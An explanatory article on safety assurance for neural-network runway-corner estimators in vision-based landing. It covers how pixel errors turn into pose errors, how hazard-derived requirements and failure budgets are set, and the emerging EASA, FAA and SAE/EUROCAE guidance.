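# Assuring a machine-learning keypoint estimator in a safety-critical perception chain

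## What a keypoint estimator does and how its errors reach the aircraft

A keypoint estimator is a neural network that takes an image and returns the image positions of particular physical points, such as the four corners of a runway or the joints of a human body. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights, which engineers set by fitting them to example images. The image positions are usually an input to a further calculation. If the real-world positions of the same points are known, geometry gives the camera's position and orientation relative to them, or pose, which a control system can act on.

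Several safety functions rely on this construction. In robot-assisted surgery, the keypoints are the joints and tips of the instruments. In driving, they are a pedestrian's limbs, whose posture can help predict where the person will go next. In spacecraft docking, they are landmarks on the target vehicle. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) recovers the pose of a parked airplane from 23 points spread over its body.

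Most of the published safety work concerns landing. Some airliners can land without pilot input, but only on runways with the highest grade of instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio antennas whose signals give the aircraft's deviation from the centreline and descent path. Fewer than 100 of the nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus airliners serve have that equipment, according to *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an undated article from Acubed, an Airbus innovation unit. Vision-based landing would supply comparable guidance from a camera on the aircraft, without ground antennas.

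### One image on its way to guidance

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes such a system for Xwing, a company working on autonomous cargo aircraft. It has a camera driver, a runway detector, a pose estimator, a tracker and a health monitor, and only the runway detector is a trained model. Other designs divide the work differently, but an image passes through much the same stages.

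The perception chain starts with a camera fixed to the airframe. Every later step depends on prior measurements of the camera's internal parameters (focal length, image centre, lens distortion) and of its position and orientation on the airframe. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023) obtains the internal parameters by marking points with known world coordinates in images taken at various distances, then solving a linear least-squares problem.

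The next step is to crop the image around the runway. A full frame in LARD, a public dataset of runway approach images labelled with the four corners, measures roughly 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and the runway often fills a small fraction of it. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) therefore give their network a window of 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. In service, a separate runway finder would have to place that window. Their experiments simulate the finder by drawing random windows until one contains the whole runway with a margin. If the runway is too large to fit, they first halve the resolution, more than once if necessary. The accuracy they measure therefore assumes that the finder has succeeded. Halving the resolution also doubles the size of an error in the original frame, so a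 2-pixel error in a half-resolution window is a 4-pixel error in the full image.

In some designs, the network also finds the runway. In the chain described in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), the detector proposes several candidate runways, each with a bounding box, a confidence score and a set of keypoints, and a selection step keeps the highest-scoring candidate above a threshold. This works if the correct runway scores highest, but at an airport with parallel runways, the image alone doesn't determine which one the aircraft should land on. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, report that such airports supply about 64% of LARDv2, a later version of the dataset. To give each of those images one correct answer, they added a small coloured square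 to the corner: red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre.

The network then returns eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate for each corner. Many designs also return an uncertainty for each coordinate. The order of the coordinates matters as much as their values, because perspective-n-point (PnP), the computation that recovers the pose, uses it to pair each image position with one surveyed corner of the runway. If the network reports a left corner in the slot for the right one, that is a gross error even if the position is precise.

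The position estimated from a single frame goes into a filter, usually a Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements from several sensors and weights each by its stated uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues (2025) note that a Kalman filter assumes Gaussian white noise of known variance, where "white" means that the error in one frame carries no information about the error in the next. This assumption is hard to meet with a camera, because successive frames of one approach show the same runway in the same light. A network that misplaces a corner once may well misplace it again, and averaging over frames then removes little of the error. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, an Airbus-led study of the whole chain from keypoints to filter, that overconfident uncertainties make the filter overweight unreliable camera updates,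 while overly cautious ones make it underuse the camera.

Guidance, the last stage, compares the filtered position with the intended approach path and produces lateral and vertical corrections. At this stage, the wrong position caused by a misplaced corner looks normal, so catching the error depends on checks elsewhere. In Xwing's design, the health monitor tests whether the corners are geometrically consistent and whether the position has jumped, and other navigation sources provide a comparison.

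### How a network turns pixels into coordinates

The early layers of an image network reduce the picture to a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, where each cell holds numbers summarising one region of the image. Keypoint estimators differ mainly in how they convert these grids to coordinates.

Direct regression flattens or averages the grids and passes the result to further layers that output the coordinates as numbers. Acubed's early network skipped keypoints and had separate outputs for distance to the runway and for deviation from the centreline and the descent path. On synthetic images, its distance estimates were typically within a few percent of the truth. At 4 km, that is an error of roughly 100 m, and a single distance figure cannot be checked against any geometry. For runway corners, Valentin and colleagues object that flattening or averaging discards the spatial layout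 the task depends on and may need many extra parameters.

A heatmap design keeps the spatial layout and produces one grid per keypoint, with high values where the point probably lies. Luo and colleagues describe the usual training method, in which engineers draw a small Gaussian bump at each keypoint's true position and training reduces the squared difference between the network's grid and this target. The cell with the highest value, the argmax, gives the position. This estimate can be no finer than one cell, and a finer grid needs additional layers that take a lot of computation to run and can be hard to train.

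Soft-argmax replaces the highest cell with a weighted average of all cells. Write $h_{ij}$ for the grid value in row $i$ and column $j$. The method first turns the values into weights that sum to one, then averages the cell positions:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{h_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{h_{i'j'}}},\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_{i,j} j\,P_{ij},\qquad \hat{y}=\sum_{i,j} i\,P_{ij}$$

If 30% of the weight falls on column 5 and 70% on column 6, the estimate is column 5.7. Averaging in this way lets a coarse grid yield positions finer than a pixel. In their 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues average over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each spanning 14 pixels of the window. The final step, which produces all four corners, has only about 1,500 learned weights.

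The averaging in soft-argmax can cause two kinds of error that matter for safety. If half the weight falls on the true corner in column 5 and half on a similar-looking taxiway edge in column 25, the estimate is column 15, which contains neither. A plain argmax would at least have picked one of the two. The second error occurs when a corner lies outside the window. Soft-argmax cannot locate it, because an average of cell positions always falls inside the grid.

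Training sets the weights in many small steps, each of which reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the predicted corners lie from the labelled ones. The images used in these steps are the training data. Developers use a second set, the validation data, to make choices that training does not, such as the network's design or when to stop. Durand and colleagues allowed up to 90,000 steps but kept the weights from around step 50,000, where the loss on the validation images was lowest. Because they used those images to choose the weights, the score on them is no longer impartial. An impartial score requires test data, which a separate team withholds from the developers until the model is finished.

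Xwing's test set held 3,488 images from nine flights, and no landing contributed images to both the training set and the test set. The model may still have seen the test runways in training, because the company deliberately trains on every runway where it expects the aircraft to operate.

### Recovering the pose by least squares

PnP searches for the pose from which the surveyed corners would appear where the network has placed them. Let $\xi_k$ be the real-world position of corner $k$ and $y_k$ its estimated image position. For a camera at position $p$ with orientation $R$, the function "project" computes where $\xi_k$ should appear in the image. The estimated pose is then

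$$(\hat{p},\hat{R})=\arg\min_{p,R}\ \sum_{k=1}^{4}\bigl\|\,y_k-\mathrm{project}(\xi_k;\,p,R)\,\bigr\|^2 .$$

The solver tries a pose, computes where the corners would fall, compares them with the network's output and adjusts the pose until the total squared discrepancy stops shrinking. If the network also supplies an uncertainty for each corner, the solver can divide each discrepancy by it so that uncertain corners count less.

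A search of this kind needs a starting guess. The simulations in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) place an aircraft 4 to 6 km from the runway and draw the starting guess around the true position, with a standard deviation of 1,000 m along the approach and 200 m sideways and in height. A real system would need a guess at least that good from another sensor or the previous frame. The problem also gets harder at shallow angles. Valentin and colleagues caution that small image errors have large effects at low altitude, and they say the standard solvers are reliable at approach angles of 1° or more.

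Four corners give eight measurements, and a full pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. That leaves two spare measurements for a consistency check, and losing one corner removes both. This happens in ordinary operation because the near corners leave the frame on final approach. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) cites this as a reason why solvers that rely on keypoints alone lose redundancy or fail, and proposes detecting runway lines as well.

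The other remedy is to reduce the number of unknowns. If inertial sensors supply the orientation, only the three position coordinates remain. *Falsification* took the aircraft's height from its barometer to improve the rest of the estimate.

### What two pixels are worth in metres

The pinhole model, the simplest camera model, gives the conversion from pixels to metres. A point $X$ metres to the side of the camera's axis and $d$ metres ahead appears $fX/d$ pixels from the image centre, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels (the lens's focal length divided by the size of one pixel). *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2023) gives the full version, which first rotates and shifts each runway point into the camera's coordinates.

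Take the two near corners of a runway of width $W$, viewed head-on from distance $d$. Their separation in the image is

$$w=\frac{fW}{d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{fW}{w}.$$

Differentiating the second expression gives the effect of a small error $\delta w$ in the measured width:

$$|\delta d|\approx\frac{fW}{w^2}\,|\delta w|=\frac{d^2}{fW}\,|\delta w| .$$

For a 45 m wide runway seen from 4 km with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, $w$ is about 34 pixels. Each pixel of error in the width moves the distance estimate by about 119 m, so 2 pixels move it by about 240 m. (Without the approximation, a width 2 pixels too large puts the aircraft 224 m too close, and one 2 pixels too small puts it 252 m too far away.)

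A sideways error behaves quite differently. Suppose all four corners shift by $\delta u$ pixels in the same direction while the runway keeps its shape, and suppose the aircraft's attitude, its orientation in space, is known. Then the pinhole formula gives

$$|\delta X|=\frac{d}{f}\,|\delta u| ,$$

which comes to 1.3 m per pixel, or 2.7 m for 2 pixels. The ratio between the two errors is $d/W$, the distance measured in runway widths, here about 89. Along-track error grows with the square of the distance and lateral error only in proportion to it:

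| Distance | Runway width in image | Along-track error from 2 pixels of width | Lateral error from a 2-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 22.5 px | 533 m | 4.0 m |
| 4 km | 33.8 px | 237 m | 2.7 m |
| 2 km | 67.5 px | 59 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 km | 135 px | 15 m | 0.7 m |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. They use only the width of the near end, whereas PnP fits all four corners together and so uses some information from the far pair. The order of magnitude is still realistic. Valentin and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that, for a typical approach and camera, errors above two pixels can mean pose errors of hundreds of metres, particularly along-track.

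The effect of a 240 m distance error depends on where the height measurement comes from. On a 3° descent path, 240 m of distance corresponds to about 12 m of height. If an independent altimeter supplies the height and the camera places the aircraft 240 m too close, guidance compares the true height with a point on the path that is 12 m too low. It then calculates that the aircraft is too high and commands a descent below the correct path. Seen from the runway, the error is about 0.18°. Acubed considered even 0.1° a lot on a descent-path scale that runs to only ±0.7°. If the height comes from the same image, it is underestimated along with the distance, so the angle stays nearly right but the height is about 12 m off.

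The lateral figure depends heavily on the known attitude. Turning the nose by 0.04° would also shift the whole runway by 2 pixels in the image. An error of 0.1° in the supplied heading shifts the predicted corners by about 5 pixels, which the solver would interpret as a sideways displacement of 7 m at 4 km.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated protection levels for a 50 m wide runway, a sharper camera and one pixel of random noise on each coordinate. These are bounds wide enough to cover rare errors and an undetected fault, so they are far larger than a typical error. At 2 km, the along-track bound exceeded 700 m when the solver had to estimate orientation as well as position, and was below 140 m when orientation was known. The sideways bound with known orientation was about 2.5 m. Estimating orientation widens the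 along-track bound partly because, when the runway is seen nearly head-on, moving along the approach shifts its corners in the image in almost the same way as pitching the nose.

Errors from outside the network also affect the distance estimate. Since $d=fW/w$, a 1% error in the focal length or the recorded runway width makes the distance wrong by 1%, or 40 m at 4 km. Klushyn and colleagues found that their predicted uncertainties matched the errors well in the image but less well once converted to position. They attributed this partly to treating the camera's parameters as exact and partly to the straight-line approximation in the conversion, which becomes inaccurate at long range.

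### Why this is not image classification

A keypoint estimator outputs a continuous quantity that almost never matches the label exactly, so its error rate is undefined until someone decides how large an error counts as a failure. An image classifier doesn't need such a threshold because it picks from a fixed list of categories. Each answer on a labelled picture is either right or wrong, and the error rate is the fraction that are wrong.

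No single pixel limit works for every distance and direction. For the same runway and camera, the along-track formula shows that keeping the distance error within 100 m requires a width error of at most 0.8 pixels at 4 km and 13.5 pixels at 1 km. A 2-pixel limit would be too loose at 4 km and needlessly strict at 1 km. A lateral limit of 3 m corresponds to about 2 pixels at 4 km and 9 pixels at 1 km. The limits in metres also tighten during the approach, since an aircraft has less room for error near the ground.

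Luo and colleagues handle this by first setting an acceptable pose error and working back through PnP to the keypoint errors that would produce it. They then treat each pixel as a category and count the pixels inside the tolerance as correct. In their example hazard table, Durand and colleagues use a simpler failure for the trained component, "Runway not detected". This yes-or-no event leaves out cases where the model finds the runway but misplaces a near corner by 3 pixels, which causes an along-track error of about 350 m at 4 km in the example above.

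## How safety objectives are set for the network

The severity of a 3-pixel error in a runway corner depends on what the network is used for. The same error from the same network might spoil a survey photograph or bring an airliner down short of the runway. Aviation engineers therefore start with what the aircraft must do, work out how that can go wrong and how badly, and then set objectives for the network.

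### From an aircraft function to a design assurance level

Suppose the function is to provide lateral and vertical guidance on final approach. Safety engineers list the ways it can fail, called failure conditions, and rate each by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The rating determines how rare the failure condition must be. It also determines the design assurance level (DAL), aviation's grade of development rigour. For large aeroplanes, the customary scale is:

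| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly some serious or fatal injuries | $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, heavier crew workload | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Crew actions well within normal ability | $10^{-3}$ | D |
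| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The probabilities suit equipment that fails at random, such as a camera or a power supply. The DAL deals with development mistakes, which have no random failure rate because an error in the code is present on every flight. At higher levels, developers must produce more evidence, and people independent of the design must check more of it.

Guidance can fail by disappearing or by being wrong. If it disappears 4 km from the runway, the crew can break off the approach, climb away and try again. This uses extra fuel and adds workload, so engineers might rate it minor or major. If the guidance is badly wrong but triggers no alarm, the crew or the autopilot may follow it into the ground. Engineers call this hazardously misleading information, and here they would rate it hazardous or catastrophic. On approach, no output is therefore much safer than a wrong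 one, so a monitor can reduce the risk by suppressing doubtful outputs, which turns some misleading outputs into lost ones.

ARP4754, the SAE guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows a component to have a lower level than the function it serves if several independent components would all have to err before the failure condition occurred. If the condition is catastrophic, either one of those components stays at level A or two of them are at level B, and none of the others may go below C. This rule offers a way to use a level C neural network in a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

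### A runway alignment system at DAL A

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) follow the procedure down to a neural network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. They work at GE companies and wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it is not FAA policy. Their hypothetical system keeps the nose aligned with the runway centreline as the aircraft slows to a stop after touchdown. They assumed DAL A to test their method on a hard case, having earlier tried it on a DAL D application.

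The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a network. The filter is meant to block images unlike those in the training data. The network returns two numbers, the aircraft's lateral distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the centreline. The flight management system determines a steering correction from all three pairs of numbers and sends it to the autopilot.

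Unlike a keypoint estimator, this network returns no corners, so the chain has no perspective-n-point step and no spare measurements that could reveal an inconsistent image. All cross-checking has to happen between channels. Requirements are still derived from hazards in the same way for both kinds of network, but few published examples of this derivation exist so far.

Only the right-wing channel has data. Paul and colleagues reused a small public model trained on images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. The images show a single runway from a camera on the right wing, and the model's creators shrank each one to a grid of 8 by 16 grey values. The nose and left-wing channels would need images from their own viewpoints.

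The hazard assessment gives two failure conditions at each of three levels. Sorted by whether the output is missing or wrong, they are:

| Level | Output missing | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole alignment system | Loss of lateral steering | Incorrect lateral steering |
| The three perception subsystems together | Loss of correction data from all three | Hazardously misleading correction from the combined set |
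| Network | Out-of-distribution input: the filter blocks the image, so the network produces nothing | Robustness failure: noise, tilt or stretching absent from the training data produces an incorrect output |

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs in kind from the training data, for instance because someone has replaced or recalibrated the sensor. The table assumes the filter catches such inputs. If the filter lets one through, the network still produces an answer, and the failure moves to the right-hand column. Paul and colleagues list how to define "off-nominal" for complex inputs such as images as an open question, so the assumption still lacks support.

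Paul and colleagues rate every condition in the table catastrophic, including the missing outputs. This differs from the approach case, where the crew can climb away after losing guidance, because an aircraft rolling at high speed needs immediate steering. An alarm that turns a misleading output into a missing one therefore helps only if a pilot or another sensor can take over. They consider one scenario in which a human can override the autopilot and another in which no one can. In the second, it is unclear who would act on the alarm.

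From these failure conditions they derive four requirements:

| Placed on | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception subsystem | Compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing |
| Network | Compute the same angle when it receives a filtered image |
| Training data | Include augmentation that exercises all known non-adversarial input variations able to affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions |
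| Flight management system | Announce a position failure when all three lateral correction inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles |

The augmentation requirement addresses the robustness failure by adding altered copies of training images, such as blurred or tilted ones. The last requirement applies downstream of the network because the network cannot detect its own mistake on an ordinary image that was not in its training data.

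### Where these requirements would let an error through

None of the four requirements specifies how accurate the network must be. A tester would have no grounds to fail a network whose angle was always 20° off, because it would still compute an angle. The first two requirements cover only the heading, and none covers lateral position, which the network also outputs and the steering depends on. A tester can confirm that the developers included a listed variation in the training data, but whether the data cover "all known" variations depends on how complete the list is. Paul and colleagues call the training-data requirement notional and put an analysis of its quality outside their scope, but a real applicant would have to resolve all of these points.

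The alarm on the flight management system is the only listed safeguard against a wrong output. Read literally, the requirement is for an alarm only when all three channels give different answers, so it stays silent if one channel is wrong and the other two agree. The flight management system might outvote the wrong channel, but this is not a listed requirement. If two channels make the same mistake, a vote would discard the one correct answer. If all three make the same mistake, neither the alarm nor a vote would detect it.

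A shared mistake is quite plausible. Low sun, a wet surface or repainted markings would affect all three cameras at once, and networks trained on similar images will have similar gaps. Paul and colleagues specify three cameras but do not require different networks or different training data. Suppose each channel is badly wrong on one landing in 1,000. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong together with probability

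$$(10^{-3})^3=10^{-9},$$

which looks like the catastrophic limit. If only a tenth of the errors have a cause common to all three channels, the probability is about $0.1\times10^{-3}=10^{-4}$, a hundred thousand times higher. Almost all of the apparent benefit comes from the independence assumption.

The requirement also leaves the alarm delay undefined, because it gives no cycle rate and no tolerance for what counts as disagreement. An aircraft rolling at 60 m/s with a heading error of 2° drifts sideways at about 2.1 m/s. At ten cycles a second, it drifts 2 m before the alarm can sound. At one cycle a second, the image rate of the public dataset, it drifts 21 m, nearly the distance from the centreline to the edge of a 45 m runway. A single cycle of chance agreement also restarts the count of disagreeing cycles.

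### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The requirements are one part of a larger safety argument. Certification of ordinary airborne software relies on tracing each piece of code back to a requirement, and nobody can do that for the weights of a network. Paul and colleagues instead use the Overarching Properties, three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit. In Michael Holloway's 2019 definitions:

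- Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness means that the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the implementation which the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

For each property, Paul and colleagues write a claim about the network component and a set of premises that would justify it. The developer must support every premise with evidence but can choose which tests and tools to use.

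The case for Intent covers the training data as well as the written requirements. A network learns its detailed behaviour from examples, so the examples specify much of what low-level requirements would specify in ordinary software. If the desired behaviour includes landing in rain and the data contain no rain, the defined behaviour is incomplete, regardless of what is in the requirements document.

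Verifying correctness requires qualification data that the developers must not see, for the same reason that they must not see test data. Assessors, in turn, must not work with the development data, because doing so may lead them to choose tests that favour or disfavour the model. Paul and colleagues verify the model once after training and optimisation, and again on the target computer or a suitable substitute.

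Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show. An engineer can search ordinary code for functions that no requirement calls for and remove them, but a network has no comparable parts. Paul and colleagues therefore base their argument on the network's behaviour. They identify every failure condition of the network component and require a mitigation for each, either in the component's own requirements or in those of the equipment downstream. They also count any wrong answer that could contribute to a higher-level failure as a failure condition, even though occasional wrong answers are normal for a trained model. They reason that if every harmful behaviour has a mitigation, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable impact.

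The argument holds if the list is complete, but they concede that this is hard to prove for a system in a real environment. They also acknowledge that their own list of two network-level conditions is partial. The argument requires only that a suitable downstream requirement exist, and leaves verifying that requirement to a separate process. In the alignment example, it therefore relies on the ten-cycle alarm, which a shared error would not trigger.

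A runway-corner estimator would need a longer list that includes corners in the wrong order, the corners of a parallel runway, an estimate drawn towards a taxiway edge, and a corner outside the cropped window. Each of these errors can produce four plausible image positions and a wrong pose, so each needs a named test or monitor.

### Turning an alert limit into a pixel tolerance

A requirement is testable when it contains a number. For a keypoint estimator, the natural starting point is the alert limit, the largest pose error the operation can tolerate. Part of that limit must be reserved for errors from outside the network, such as those in the supplied heading, the camera mounting or the recorded runway width.

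For small errors, the pose changes roughly in proportion to the keypoint errors. Let $e_k$ be the error in keypoint coordinate $k$, in pixels, and let $a_{ik}$ be the number of metres by which one pixel of that error moves position component $i$. If $L_i$ is the alert limit for component $i$ and $b_i$ the share reserved for other sources, the requirement is

$$\Bigl|\sum_k a_{ik}e_k\Bigr|+b_i\le L_i .$$

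In the worst case, every coordinate errs by the full tolerance $t$ in the most harmful direction. The largest safe tolerance is then

$$t=\min_i\ \frac{L_i-b_i}{\sum_k|a_{ik}|}.$$

This example again uses the 45 m runway and the 3,000-pixel focal length, at a distance of 2 km, with only the two near corners. The alert limits, invented for illustration, are 60 m along the track and 10 m sideways.

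A 1% uncertainty in focal length and runway width takes up 20 m of the along-track error budget, leaving 40 m for the network. An error of one pixel in the runway's image width changes the estimated distance by 29.6 m. The two corners can err in opposite directions, so a tolerance of $t$ on each allows a width error of $2t$. The tolerance is therefore $t=40/(2\times29.6)$, or about 0.7 pixels.

A combined error of 0.15° in heading and camera mounting accounts for 5.2 m of the 10 m allowed sideways, leaving 4.8 m for the network. Shifting all the corners together by one pixel moves the estimated position sideways by 0.67 m, so the tolerance for such a shift is about 7 pixels. The along-track tolerance is ten times tighter and therefore sets the requirement that each corner's horizontal coordinate be accurate to within 0.7 pixels at 2 km.

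That figure is cautious because it leaves out the far corners and real errors seldom all point in the worst direction. Developers can recover some of the margin by setting the requirement on the weighted sum instead of on each coordinate. They would then accept a large shift common to both corners while still rejecting a small change in width. The drawback is that the test would depend on the camera and the runway as well as on the network.

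### Dividing the permitted failure rate

The tolerance defines a failure, and a second number limits how often one may occur. Suppose the safety assessment rates a misleading position on approach as hazardous, and the engineers limit its probability to $10^{-7}$ per approach. They reserve half of that for causes outside the keypoints, such as a wrong runway survey, which leaves $5\times10^{-8}$ for the keypoints, or one approach in 20 million.

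No one needs to demand that of the network alone. A keypoint failure becomes misleading information only if the monitor misses it and a comparison with another navigation source misses it too:

$$P_{\text{misleading}}=P(N)\;P(M\mid N)\;P(C\mid N,M).$$

Here $N$ is a network error beyond tolerance, $M$ a miss by the monitor and $C$ a miss by the comparison. If each check misses one in 100 of the errors that reach it, the network's allowance rises to

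$$P(N)\le\frac{5\times10^{-8}}{10^{-2}\times10^{-2}}=5\times10^{-4},$$

or one approach in 2,000.

$P(M\mid N)$ is the monitor's miss rate on only those approaches where the network has failed, and it may be much higher than the monitor's average miss rate over all approaches. If low sun impairs both and the monitor misses half of the network's errors, the result is $5\times10^{-4}\times0.5\times10^{-2}=2.5\times10^{-6}$, fifty times the budget. Each check therefore needs its own independence requirement, for example a different sensor or a method that doesn't rely on the same image features.

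Converting an allowance per approach to one per image also requires an assumption about how long errors last. A 60-second approach at ten images a second contains 600 images. If errors struck each image independently and one bad image were enough to cause harm, the allowance per image would be about $8\times10^{-7}$. If errors persisted for a whole approach, it would be close to $5\times10^{-4}$. A useful requirement therefore specifies how long an error must last before it counts, which depends on how quickly the filter and the autopilot respond.

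Missing output needs a separate budget. Suppose the operator accepts that the vision system will cause one in 1,000 approaches to be abandoned. If a monitor falsely rejects one image in 10,000, independently, and each rejection ends the approach, it would interrupt nearly 6% of approaches. Designers can require several rejections in a row before raising the alarm, which is presumably why the GE example waits ten cycles. This reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real error.

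Whether a network should have a failure probability is still disputed. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two standards bodies on their draft for machine learning in aircraft, treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of some error. Paul and colleagues ask how to quantify a model's failure probability as engineers do for a sensor, and leave the question open. The allocation above treats the network like a sensor because its formula requires a value for $P(N)$. A model can satisfy every process objective and still misplace a corner on one approach in 2,000, so the system around it has to be designed to tolerate that error rate.

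### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned activities that give confidence in a component whose behaviour is learned from data. It developed the process with Daedalean, a Zurich company working on autonomous flight, in a joint project that ended with a 2020 report. Their example was a visual landing system whose network estimates the four runway corners, so they developed the process using the same kind of network considered here.

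Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements descend on the left to code at the bottom, and tests climb on the right back to the requirements. A trained model exists in two forms, first on the developers' computers and later on the aircraft's, and the process gives each form its own descent and climb. For a corner estimator, the steps of the resulting W run as follows:

1. Engineers pass down the requirements from the perception subsystem, including the pixel tolerance and the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work.
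2. The data team collects and labels images, divides them into training, validation and test sets and checks each set against the ODD.
3. Before training, developers fix the type of network, the loss function and the measures by which they will judge it.
4. They train the network and use the validation images to choose among versions.
5. They verify the chosen model on the test images. This is the middle peak of the W.
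6. They convert the model for the aircraft's processor, perhaps by storing its weights with fewer digits.
7. They verify the converted model on that processor and integrate it with the rest of the system.
8. Reviewers confirm that the data and learning steps followed the plan, and engineers test the whole subsystem against its original requirements.

Step 7 is included because converting the network can shift its estimate of a corner's position. If rounding the weights caused a shift of 0.2 pixels, that would be more than a quarter of a 0.7-pixel tolerance, and a test on the developers' computers would never reveal it.

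In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA adjusts the objectives, and how rigorously applicants must meet them, to each application's risk. At the most critical levels, applicants must satisfy many objectives with independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the verification. At lower levels, they must satisfy these objectives without independence, and for the least critical uses they may omit some.

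The list of objectives also depends on the human's role. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting people, Level 2 systems as deciding or acting under human oversight, and Level 3 systems as operating with little or no human intervention. A corner estimator that draws a suggested path on a pilot's display would fall under Level 1. The same network would fall under Level 2 or 3 if it steered the aircraft, though its pixel tolerance might not change.

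Methods from outside aviation start from the same point. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, developers refine vehicle-level safety requirements into requirements on the AI system and its datasets, support them with an assurance argument and keep monitoring after release. It complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. AMLAS, a 2021 method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of a written safety case. One of its example requirements is to locate a feature within 5 pixels of its true position. The GE requirements include no figure of this kind. Neither document gives the right number for a given system, so the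 developer still has to do the allocation.

### Existing standards with a safeguard around the network

Some researchers have tried to certify a network under existing rules. Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and Florian Holzapfel took a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images and compared its development with the current airborne standards. In 2022 they concluded that a low-criticality system, at DAL D, could meet all the objectives, given certain assumptions about how the developers work. The main reason is that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, doesn't require developers at level D to trace code to low-level requirements or to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Those are the objectives that a network cannot meaningfully meet.

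Level C, unlike level D, requires evidence about the inside of each network. In a 2023 follow-up, the same researchers and two colleagues raised the sign reader to DAL C by running two dissimilar networks side by side. ARP4754 allows two independent level D components to support a level C function, so the architectural safeguard takes the place of that evidence.

Keypoint estimators could use the same method, with two complications. The first is that corner estimates from two networks almost always differ slightly, so the comparison needs its own tolerance. A loose tolerance misses shared and moderate errors, while a tight one interrupts good approaches. The second is that networks with different designs can fail in the same weather if they were trained on the same images, so a difference in design does not show that their errors are independent.

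### Where the rules stand in October 2026

No finished aviation standard yet covers the assurance of a trained network. The main European and joint documents are all in progress:

| Document | Scope | State |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
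| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed 10 November 2025; comments closed March 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Development and assurance of systems with machine learning | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

Issue 02 is the most usable of these for an applicant today. EASA does not regard it as definitive, but can apply it to a project through a certification review item. This is a document that records how the agency and the applicant will settle a novel point. EASA describes Proposed Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

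Binding rules will come from the rulemaking that began with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular aviation domains. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the first rules would limit how critical an AI system may be and forbid learning in operation. Developers could still retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says in the same article that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that share decisions with people, and none until 2050 for systems that people cannot override. The GE scenario without a human belongs to the last group.

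In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot on their joint standard and aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists publication for the end of December, with guidance on use cases to follow in June 2027. The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, and developers cannot use it if the hazard assessment assigns the machine-learning component a level above C.

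In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. Paul and colleagues cite it for the principle of using existing standards wherever they fit. They therefore apply the Overarching Properties to the network component and keep conventional equipment under the usual standards. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance.

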